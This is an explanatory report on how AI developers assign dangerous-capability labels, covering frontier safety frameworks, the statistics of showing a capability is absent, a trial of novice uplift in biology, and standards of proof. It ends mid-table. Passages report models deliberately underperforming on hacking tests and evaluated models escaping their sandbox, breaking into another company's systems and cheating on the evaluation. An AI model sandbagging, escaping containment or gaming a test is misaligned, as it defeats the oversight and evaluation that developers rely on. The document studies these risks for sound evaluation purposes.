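# Dangerous-capability labels for AI models: should they be judged by accuracy, by their effects, or by both?

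## What is a dangerous-capability label, and what depends on it?

A dangerous-capability label is an official statement by an AI developer, testing institute or regulator that a model does or does not belong in a category of dangerous capability. A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable severe harm, such as substantial help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. In *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed its model Astra at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Astra was the first OpenAI model at that level, which requires stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model: restricted access, training to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring, and protection against theft.

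Most such labels come from frontier safety frameworks, documents in which a developer sets out beforehand how it will test its most advanced models and respond to the results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, traces the idea to 2023 and counts twelve companies with a published framework by December 2025. Nine of the twelve use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, described in advance, at which a label applies and safeguards are required. The frameworks began as voluntary promises. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one that explains how they define and assess their thresholds, and signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable tiers of risk in terms of what models can do.

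A dangerous-capability label describes a model and triggers restrictions. People can reasonably disagree about whether to judge the label by its accuracy or by its effects.

### From a test result to a restriction

The developer of a hypothetical model, Heron, wants to know whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Staff and outside biologists start with threat modelling, which doesn't involve the model itself. They describe how an attack could happen and where amateurs usually fail. In this example, they agree that the obstacle is laboratory skill rather than book knowledge.

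The developer then chooses how to test Heron. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's report on its members' practices, describes three common kinds of test, and the developer uses all three. A relative assessment compares Heron's scores on standard biology tests with those of an older model that the developer judged safe enough to release. Heron scores higher, so the developer can't clear it on this basis. A bottleneck assessment checks whether Heron can coach a beginner through laboratory protocols, since the experts named that as the obstacle. Heron sometimes can. The third test is a threat simulation, in which 80 novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the core steps, half of them with Heron and half without.

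Suppose 14 of the 40 novices with Heron succeed (35%), compared with 6 of the 40 without it (15%), a gain of 20 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is √(0.35 × 0.65/40 + 0.15 × 0.85/40), or about 0.094. Because the groups are small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 1.5 to 38.5 points. Heron's effect could be anywhere from almost no help to more than tripling a novice's chance of success.

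The figure also depends on how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's best performance, an effort called elicitation. A model that scores badly may lack the skill, but it may also have refused to answer, or the testers may have given it clumsy instructions and no tools. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to testing its models with suitable scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and computing time. It also concedes that outsiders may put much more effort into elicitation than the company's own evaluators do. A genuine success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't find it.

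Next the developer compares the result with the threshold, which is usually described in words rather than set as a score. The relevant threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A committee must judge whether a gain of 20 points is significant help, and whether it would persist outside a test site where somebody else had bought the equipment, because the simulation doesn't settle either question.

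After reading everything, the committee's members think there is about a 60% chance that Heron has crossed the threshold. Whether that is enough depends on the standard of proof, which is the probability the developer requires before it applies the label. The committee could find that Heron has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or issue a precautionary label, which means treating the model as if it had crossed without finding that it has. Heron's committee issues a precautionary label, and the developer publishes it in the system card, the technical document that accompanies a release.

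The developer must then put safeguards in place. For its own threshold of this kind, Anthropic lists classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous exchanges), exemptions for trusted users, continual testing in which its own testers and paid outsiders try to get around the blocks, and security controls. Security matters because anyone who steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can run it without the safeguards.

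The label on Heron describes what the model *can* do, not what it *tends* to do (its propensity). Propensity matters less when the worry is misuse, because the user supplies the bad intention. It matters a great deal when the worry is sabotage by the AI system itself, because a model that could corrupt its developer's safety tests but never would is a different case from one that would. For that threat, Anthropic promises to report on both capabilities and propensities. Google DeepMind first decides whether the model has reached the capability level, then lets a low propensity count in deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

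A related distinction is between hazard and risk. A hazard is something that could do harm, while risk also depends on how likely and how severe that harm is, given who can access the hazard and what protections are in place. Heron on an isolated computer with no users has the same capability as Heron on the open internet but poses far less risk. Capability labels mostly name hazards, and evaluators mostly base them on tests run before safeguards are added. Google DeepMind assesses "inherent" risk by comparing the model without safeguards to the threshold, and "residual" risk by looking at what remains once safeguards are in place. Someone who tries the public version of Heron, gets a refusal and concludes that the label was wrong has tested the safeguards rather than the underlying capability.

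### How three developers name their levels

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all follow some version of this sequence, but they have revised their frameworks repeatedly and now differ in what a label commits them to. The second edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting it, though OpenAI's post on Astra two weeks later still referred readers to the April 2025 edition. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026, and Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect that July.

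| Developer | Levels | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | *High*: could amplify existing routes to severe harm. *Critical*: could open unprecedented new routes | High: adequate safeguards before deployment. Critical: adequate safeguards during development too | An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends; company leadership decides |
| Anthropic | Four thresholds without numbered levels: known-type chemical or biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Company plans for each threshold, beside more demanding recommendations for the whole industry | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
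| Google DeepMind | *Critical Capability Levels* for severe harm; *Tracked Capability Levels* for significant but lesser harm; *alert thresholds* slightly below the Critical levels | An assessment of residual risk and a judgment that security is adequate; for Critical levels also a safety case | "The appropriate governance function" |

The table's description of the two levels follows OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, and the news site AiNews reports that leadership makes the final decision. Flynn, King and Dragan explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that a safety case involves a detailed analysis to show that the developer has reduced the risks to a manageable level.

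Similar-sounding levels can cover different things. In biology, according to the text that METR quotes, OpenAI's High level applies when a model gives novices meaningful help in creating *known* threats. Its Critical level applies when a model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when a model connected to equipment can do all the engineering or synthesis without a person. OpenAI measures the novices' gain against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind measures against a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, suggests a world with only the best models of 2023. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's, even if both companies assessed it correctly.

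The link between label and restriction has also loosened, most visibly at Anthropic. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the first version of the policy tied each capability level to required measures, called AI Safety Levels, and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It still promises to delay developing a highly capable model when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It now uses the term "AI Safety Level" only for safeguards on existing models.

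Google DeepMind also considers competitors when deciding whether to release a model. If another company's public model is equally capable and has weak safeguards, releasing one more such model adds little risk, and Google DeepMind may count that in favour of release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 edition, objected that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. The complaint was fair, although no OpenAI model had reached that level at the time, and it became much more relevant in practice in the summer of 2026.

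At all three companies, the people who decide on the label work for the company whose product it restricts. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment. Anthropic's written policy goes somewhat further. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve a risk report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on what competitors' models already make possible. Anthropic also requires outside review if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need.

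Anthropic counts its automated-research threshold as crossed if its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In July 2026 the company clarified that the threshold is not crossed if gains from AI, however large, only offset a slowdown elsewhere and keep progress steady. Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent applies to a model that developers have already used to speed up AI progress substantially. Labels like these depend on events in the industry as well as on what a model can do, so no test of the model alone could confirm them.

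### Two standards, and three things to judge

Evidential accuracy is how well a label fits the evidence available when the developer issued it and, if they later become known, the facts. A false label attributes a dangerous capability to a model that lacks it. A missed capability is a dangerous capability that the model has but the developer denies or omits in the label. Downstream effects are the results of issuing a label, including restrictions, costs, protection, publicity and changes in behaviour. These two standards come from older arguments about scientific hypotheses and test scores, which this report applies to AI labels. The developers' frameworks do not supply them.

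A label's effects are separate from the effects of the capability it describes, but the two are easy to confuse because thresholds often mention harm. Google DeepMind, for example, reserves its cyber level for models whose help to attackers would mean "additional expected harm at severe scale". An estimate of that harm is part of what the label claims, so if the estimate is wrong, the label is inaccurate. Whether announcing the level protects anybody is a question about the label's downstream effects. Someone who judges labels only by accuracy may therefore still have to estimate the harm a capability would cause.

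Some of the disagreement also goes away once we specify what is being judged. In Heron's case, it could be the evaluators' belief, the decision to restrict access, or the public label. The belief, which is the 60% estimate, should fit the evidence, and the convenience of a higher or lower figure is no reason to adopt it. The decision should also take consequences into account, since it can be wise to restrict a model at a probability of 10% if the harm would be bad enough. The public label is the hard case because it resembles both. It seems to make a claim about Heron, but people also issue it deliberately, knowing that others will act on it.

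The probability estimate, the label and the restrictions can vary separately. If three committees each put the probability that a model has crossed a threshold at 60%, one might publish "has crossed the threshold", another "we are treating it as if it had", and the third nothing. The same label can also lead to tight restrictions at one time and looser ones at another, as when Google DeepMind takes competitors' models into account. Someone who complains that "the label was wrong" may really object to the restrictions, and improving those would resolve the complaint without changing the label.

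One more distinction concerns time. A label can be justified when the developer issues it and still turn out false, and a careless one can turn out true. Astra shows how the two questions separate. On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company stated that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. By 1 September, as OpenAI reported, it had gathered more evidence, run further evaluations and come to believe that Astra did meet the threshold. If the August evidence really left the matter open, the August statement was justified, and it would have been just as justified had the later tests come out the other way. Nor does the September finding show that the August statement was careful, since a hasty warning would have come true as well. (And "come true" here means on the strength of OpenAI's own further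 testing, which is better evidence but is not the same thing as the facts.)

Retrospective reviews tend to mix these questions. Anthropic promises to review certain decisions to use a model internally, discussing how it made them and whether they still appear reasonable in light of new information. How it made them concerns justification, but whether they still appear reasonable depends partly on facts that the decision-makers could not have had.

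Two invented cases illustrate the dispute. In the first, a developer tests its model Heron thoroughly, finds strong evidence that it can help amateurs make a biological weapon, and publishes the label. A group that had never thought of using an AI model gets the idea from the announcement, the safeguards are not yet good enough to stop it, and people die as a result. In the second, a developer labels its model Plover dangerous with almost no evidence that it is. The label frees money for security, and six months later the new controls stop a theft of a far more capable model stored beside Plover. Someone who judges labels by accuracy will defend the first label and object to the second, while someone who judges them by effects will do the reverse. Anyone who uses both standards has to say how to judge a label when they conflict.

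## What would make a label accurate, and how can that be checked?

The label on Heron is accurate if Heron can help an amateur make a biological weapon. This is hard to check because two testers can get different results from the same model if one gives it better instructions and tools. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, draw on a long tradition in the philosophy of human ability, which holds that a person can do something if she would succeed if she tried. On their account, a model has a capability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". The conditions include the prompt, any surrounding software and the method of sampling the model's answers.

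Harding and Sharadin count an output as an attempt at addition if aiming at addition best explains it, and they take no position on whether models have intentions. They test this by changing the input. If a model is really adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the "+" sign. A model told to answer "57" to everything gets this sum right but fails the test.

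Their account explains why elicitation matters so much. A failed test shows only that the model failed under the testers' conditions, whereas the definition asks whether it would succeed under any. Harding and Sharadin argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly changes how often it tries, not how well it does when it tries, so a model that refuses has probably kept the capability. (They admit that perfect refusal training is a hard case. If no prompt could ever make the model try, we would want to say that it had lost the ability, and their definition may imply that it hadn't.)

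They require reliability because a program that printed random words would eventually print a correct answer to any question. But how reliable a model must be depends on the capability. For some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, they note that a single situation in which the model does it may be enough to worry us. Biological weapons seem similar because an attacker needs only one success, although he also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

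Taken literally, then, the claim that a model lacks a capability means that no prompt, tool or trick would ever bring it out, and nobody could check that. A developer can make a checkable claim by stating the limits of the search, for example that Heron didn't succeed after a stated number of hours of expert prompting, or after fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) that cost a stated amount. Similarly, Harding and Sharadin propose measuring how hard a capability is to elicit by the computing power needed for fine-tuning.

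Many thresholds, including Anthropic's for known weapons, concern what people can do with a model's help. Harding and Sharadin treat "inexperienced programmers can make malware with this model" as a separate sort of claim, one that could be true even if the model can't make malware by itself, and they leave it for another paper. A model can also do better alone than people do with its help. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments, experts averaged 22%, novices with models scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Part of that gap may exist because the models tested alone were newer. But Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found within a single study that models alone often did better than the novices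 using them, so a developer who tests only the model can overestimate what its users could do.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude that tests can put a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, because testers have no way to know when they have seen the best it can do. Their example is CyberSecEval 2, which tests how well models find and exploit software vulnerabilities. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. With new scaffolding from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it had several attempts.

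Even with perfect elicitation, no number of failed attempts can prove that a model's success rate is zero. Suppose testers give Heron n independent attempts at a task and every attempt fails. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For n = 100 the bound is 2.95%, so the testers still can't exclude a success rate of nearly 3%. They need 299 straight failures to bring the bound below 1%, and almost 3,000 to bring it below 0.1%. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026), a statistics paper that uses the same formula, cautions that an estimated rate of zero doesn't prove that the real rate is zero.

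Whether 1% is low enough depends on how many times an attacker can try. By the same arithmetic, someone who makes 299 attempts at a 1% success rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. That may be tolerable when each attempt takes weeks of laboratory work. It is much less tolerable for a software exploit, where a script might make thousands of attempts overnight and check the results automatically.

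In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi require testers to demonstrate absence. Testers choose a threshold rate and may conclude that the capability is absent only if their results would be sufficiently unlikely were the true rate at or above that threshold. The researchers applied this standard to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings had too little statistical power to support the policy claims that accompanied them.

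Power is the chance that a test will establish absence when the capability really is absent. The test above has 299 attempts and allows no successes, so a model with a true success rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, still has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once and not being cleared. If the testers allow up to two successes, the risk of not clearing that model falls to under 3%, but they need 628 attempts to keep the same protection against wrongly clearing a model at the 1% threshold.

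Bukkapatnam and Karuturi reduce the number of trials with a sequential test, in which testers check a running total after every attempt and stop once it is decisive. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the formula. Each failure adds log((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)) to the total and each success adds log(p1/p0), where p0 is the threshold success rate and p1 is the lower rate that the testers hope is the true one. With p0 at 1%, p1 at 0.1% and a 5% risk of error in either direction, a failure adds about 0.009 and a success subtracts 2.3. The testers declare the capability absent when the total reaches 2.94, which takes 326 straight failures, and a single success means they need about 254 more. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that the test reduces the average number of trials by up to 40% when the capability is truly absent.

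They also correct for testing many capabilities at once. If a developer tests ten capabilities with a 5% risk of wrongly clearing each, the chance of at least one wrong clearance can reach 40%. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the permitted risk by ten, which raises the number of consecutive failures needed to clear each capability from 299 to 528.

All these figures assume that attempts are independent, that the success rate stays constant, and that test attempts resemble the real ones. Misuse breaks each assumption. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a company laboratory, works through several of the consequences. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, so the answers tend to go right or wrong together. If 299 prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they carry about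 as much information as 157 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 1.9%. (Kaur warns that this correction is only a first approximation.)

Real attackers also learn as they go. An expert who sends a model a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, has made one attempt in Kaur's terms. A second attempt requires starting again with a different operator or random seed. A clean test result also can't be used to set a limit on harm in actual use without some reason to think that the test prompts resemble the requests people will actually make. A model could fail every item on the test and still succeed on a whole family of requests that nobody thought to include.

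It can even be unclear what a developer has counted. In the model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported harmful answers on four of 328 prompts, but as Kaur points out, it had sampled five answers per prompt, or 1,640 in all. Anthropic didn't publish how many of those 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers can estimate how many prompts can lead to a harmful answer but not how often a user would receive one.

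Kaur still defends clean results as evidence against common failures. A model that misbehaved on 1% of prompts would have only a 0.5% chance of completing 520 independent prompts without a failure, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance would be 59%. For the rarest harms, Kaur thinks developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

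An alternative is to show that a model falls well short of the dangerous capability. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019 that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Developers who argue from inability need to show a wide margin because scaffolding added later might make any model more capable. If Heron couldn't manage even the easy preliminary steps of a protocol, its developer could be fairly confident that it would fail the hard ones, without running thousands of trials. This works less well as models improve, because fewer of them fall that far short.

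Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats upper bounds as achievable. It defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on how badly particular models could score on a measure of risk in a particular deployment. This conflicts less with Barnett and Thiergart's view than it seems to, because they concede that for misuse, evaluators only have to be better than attackers at drawing out the capability. An upper bound on misuse therefore depends on whether a developer's testers can outdo everyone who might get hold of the model. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a nation state, and once someone leaks or steals the weights, the testers lose most of their advantage.

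### Where the errors come from

False labels often come from tests that are easier than causing the harm they stand for. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, points out that nobody can check directly whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help. Evaluators may instead check whether the model helps people pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. Models can master such proxies quickly. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes Lab-Bench, a biology test from July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview was scoring 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79% scored by human experts with internet access. That doesn't show the model was dangerous, since someone who can correct written instructions may still be unable to carry them out.

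Leaked test items cause false labels too. If a model's training data included the questions and answers, it can repeat the answers without having the skill. Harding and Sharadin cite research showing that GPT-4 had largely memorised a dataset used to test causal reasoning. A model can also rely on a shortcut. BERT, an older language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by treating shared words as a sign that it did. Its scores dropped when researchers wrote examples in which that rule gave the wrong answer. New questions expose both problems, which is one reason to keep some test items secret.

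The same sort of proxy can also make a test miss a capability, if the test covers one route to harm and the model is good at another. More often, perhaps, testers fail to bring out the model's full ability. It is harder to deal with a model that underperforms deliberately, like the one Barnett and Thiergart describe, which recognises a test of its hacking skills and does badly on purpose. Fine-tuning may reveal the hidden skill if people can supply examples of good performance, but they can't supply examples of an attack that no human has thought of. Trying the test first on another model with a known capability doesn't solve this either. As Kaur notes, if the first model does its best and the new one doesn't, the developer will overestimate how well the test catches dangerous models.

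Developers also miss capabilities by testing too rarely or too coarsely. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model danger as a single scale and write r(u) for the tests' sensitivity at level u. The chance of missing a model past the threshold is exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from the threshold to the model's true level. If sensitivity is constant at 2 per unit of danger, testers miss 37% of models half a unit past the threshold, 14% of those one unit past and 2% of those two units past. Tests are therefore most likely to miss models that have only just crossed the threshold, so developers find out late. More tests near the threshold would shorten the delay.

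Bova and colleagues assume that no system ever passes a test beyond its real ability, so their model leaves out labels for capabilities a system lacks. Leaked test answers would break that assumption. Their result supports the claim that if tests can miss real capabilities but never produce false positives, estimates of danger will be too low on average.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), but it wasn't clear whether novices could use such help to do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this between June and August 2025 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people)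 or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people), with the models' safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone through tasks modelling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals but no protocols, and the assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main measure, chosen in advance, was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95%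 credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. Participants with AI access also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored.

A developer couldn't confidently label these models dangerous on that evidence. The measure chosen in advance showed no benefit. The researchers designed the analysis that gave the more favourable estimate after seeing how few people had finished, and its interval includes no effect and even a slight hindrance. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. That difference was statistically significant only among participants who had attended nearly all the sessions, and one significant result among several comparisons is weak evidence.

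But the developer couldn't clear the models either. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but only nine people finished the core tasks. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Heron's invented trial gave a clearer answer with about half as many participants because it had 20 successes.

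A rough calculation shows how little a null result from such a trial should change anyone's mind. Suppose a committee thinks there is a 60% chance that a model doubles novices' odds of success, and otherwise that it has no effect. The trial would find no significant difference 64% of the time if the model doubles the odds and about 95% of the time if it does nothing. The committee should multiply its odds of 1.5 by 0.64/0.95, which gives about 1.0. Its probability falls from 60% to 50%. (This uses only the lack of a significant difference. The slightly lower completion rate in the AI group would push the figure down a little further.)

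The results also don't establish what would happen outside the laboratory. Participants had equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, and did the steps as separate tasks, which probably made success easier. But they had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by a co-author of the trial, says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

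Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on attackers' lack of laboratory experience, since the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. The trial gives their argument some support, because more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which the researchers had expected beginners to find difficult. The low completion rate for the whole sequence is less reassuring if an attacker needs only some of the steps.

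The models have also changed since the trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) describes a review of the participants' conversations by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research institute RAND. It reports that the models frequently gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, and that 2026 models give more accurate advice. If bad advice was part of what held the novices back, the trial may understate what newer models can do. However, novices with accurate advice may still be unable to complete an experiment. In Zhang's study, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without them (interval 2.63 to 6.87), a far larger gain than any in the laboratory results.

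Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. GovAI recommends running such trials every six months, separately from product releases, because a rigorous trial takes too long to fit a release schedule. For now, a developer who cites laboratory evidence about a new model will usually be citing a trial of an older one.

### Scoring a labeller when the truth seldom comes out

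The standard measures for judging a medical diagnostic test also apply to labels. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that receive the label, and specificity is the share of other models that don't. A developer can improve one at the expense of the other by changing its standard of proof. If it applies the label at a probability of 20% instead of 60%, it will miss fewer dangerous capabilities but issue more false labels. The best balance depends partly on how serious each kind of error is.

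High sensitivity and specificity don't guarantee that most labels are true. Suppose that 10 of 100 models have a dangerous capability, and that a tester has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. The tester labels nine of the dangerous models and, by mistake, nine of the 90 others, so half of the labels are false. Of the 82 models without a label, only one is dangerous. The tester would therefore seem much less accurate to someone who checked only the labeled models than to someone who checked only the unlabeled ones.

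Kaur applies the same idea to red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. If a team succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure is strong evidence that a model is acceptable. A committee that initially put the probability of danger at 60% should lower it to about 14%. If the team also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure should lower the committee's estimate only to 50%. Readers therefore can't tell how much a failure means if developers publish only the success rate against dangerous models.

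A committee's probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, about 60% of the models it gives a 60% chance of having crossed a threshold have crossed it. But a committee could be perfectly calibrated by giving every model the average rate, which wouldn't distinguish between them. The Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, reflects both calibration and the ability to distinguish between models, and lower scores are better. If the committee gives Heron a 60% chance, the score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if Heron has crossed the threshold and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it hasn't.

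A precautionary label should be judged differently. Heron's committee never claimed that Heron had crossed the threshold, so it would be unfair to count the label as false if Heron turns out to be harmless. Evaluators can still score the committee's 60% estimate. They can also assess its precautionary labels as a group, since a developer whose precautionary labels almost never prove right is probably overestimating the danger.

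All these measures require knowing whether a model really has the capability, and few organisations could, or should, run a full test of whether amateurs can make a weapon with its help. One partial substitute is for developers to test their evaluators on some models known to have a capability, perhaps because it was trained in, and others known to lack it, without telling the evaluators which is which. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build models with known capabilities for this purpose but almost never publish how often their tests detect them. Developers could also retest old models with new scaffolding and count how many clearances they have to withdraw. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's score on CyberSecEval 2 jumped from 5% to 100%, which would have undermined any clearance based on the first result.

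Another option is to score predictions that can later be checked against results. Before the laboratory trial reported its results, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict them. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The forecasts were about 5 percentage points too high for the internet group and 22 points too high for the AI group, so most of the error came from overestimating what the models would add. One trial is too few to judge anyone's accuracy, but a developer that published such forecasts before every major test would build up a record within a few years.

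Real events can settle whether some labels were accurate. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recounts OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, exploited an unknown vulnerability and broken into systems at another company, Hugging Face. An earlier claim that those models couldn't do this would now count as a missed capability. The break-in proved their skill, but the models also obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation, which made their test scores less trustworthy.

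Events of this kind reveal missed capabilities much more readily than false labels. If Heron's developer blocks dangerous requests and no attack follows, the label may have been true and the safeguards effective, or Heron may never have been dangerous. A year without a known attack is also weak evidence that a model was rightly cleared, because perhaps nobody tried to misuse it, or nobody noticed. Even when an attacker has used a model, investigators have to ask whether he would have succeeded without it. A developer's record will therefore always be patchy, especially if it publishes no probabilities. A statement that the developer "cannot rule out" a capability is compatible with both a 2% chance and a 70% chance, so hardly any later event could show the statement to be wrong.

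## Does deciding that the evidence is sufficient require weighing consequences?

Suppose Heron's committee first estimates a 60% chance that the model has crossed the threshold, then lowers that to 12% after a larger trial. The members agree about the evidence, but they can still disagree about whether a 12% chance justifies a label. More statistics won't settle this, because the answer depends on how bad it would be to wrongly apply the label or wrongly withhold it.

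Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, made this argument about science in general, to show that even a perfect scientist would have to make value judgments. Other writers had already observed that people need values to decide to do science and to choose their problems, and that scientists bring their prejudices to work. Rudner thought these arguments too weak, since a critic could answer that such choices come before the science and that good scientists try to overcome their prejudices.

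Rudner assumes that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be ethically, so nobody can accept a hypothesis without making a value judgment. Rudner says we would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Before the Manhattan Project's scientists detonated the first atomic bomb, they had to accept the hypothesis that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and Rudner wonders how high a probability they demanded.

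The value judgment is easiest to see in statistics, where researchers must choose a significance level. Rudner quotes a textbook according to which the three levels in common use (5%, 1% and 0.3%) have no rigorous theoretical justification. The choice would have mattered in Heron's first trial. The 95% confidence interval for the novices' gain ran from 1.5 to 38.5 percentage points, but the 99% interval ran from −4.3 to 44.3, which includes zero. With the same data from 80 people, a committee would therefore conclude that Heron helps novices if it worked at the 5% level but not if it worked at the 1% level.

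(Rudner describes the 5% level as being wrong once in every twenty times. Strictly, it limits false alarms to one in twenty among the cases where there is no effect, but somebody still has to choose the level.)

Rudner's argument about scientists fits AI labels better than it fits much of science, because labels are designed to trigger safeguards, while a physicist may accept a theory without anyone doing anything differently. Some philosophers replied to Rudner that scientists should only report probabilities, but a developer that applies a label does more than report a probability. The consequences of error affect whether the committee's 12% estimate is high enough to act on, but not the estimate itself.

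### Calculating the standard of proof

If the committee can put rough numbers on the two mistakes, it can calculate the standard of proof. Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, F the cost of a false label and M the cost of a missed capability. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. If the committee applies the label, it makes a mistake only when the model lacks the capability, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it doesn't apply the label, the expected cost is pM. Labelling is cheaper when

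(1 − p)F < pM, or p > F/(F + M).

Only the ratio of the two harms matters. The same rule appears wherever people must choose between two errors. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a paper on allocating donated kidneys, uses it to decide when a kidney should leave the normal allocation sequence. Kaur applies similar reasoning to AI, and derives how much evidence is needed to deploy a model from the relative harms of missing a danger and delaying a release unnecessarily.

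The table shows three cases for a model with a 12% chance of having the capability. One unit is the loss from putting full safeguards on a model that doesn't need them.

| F | M | Standard of proof | Expected cost of labelling | Expected cost of not labelling | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
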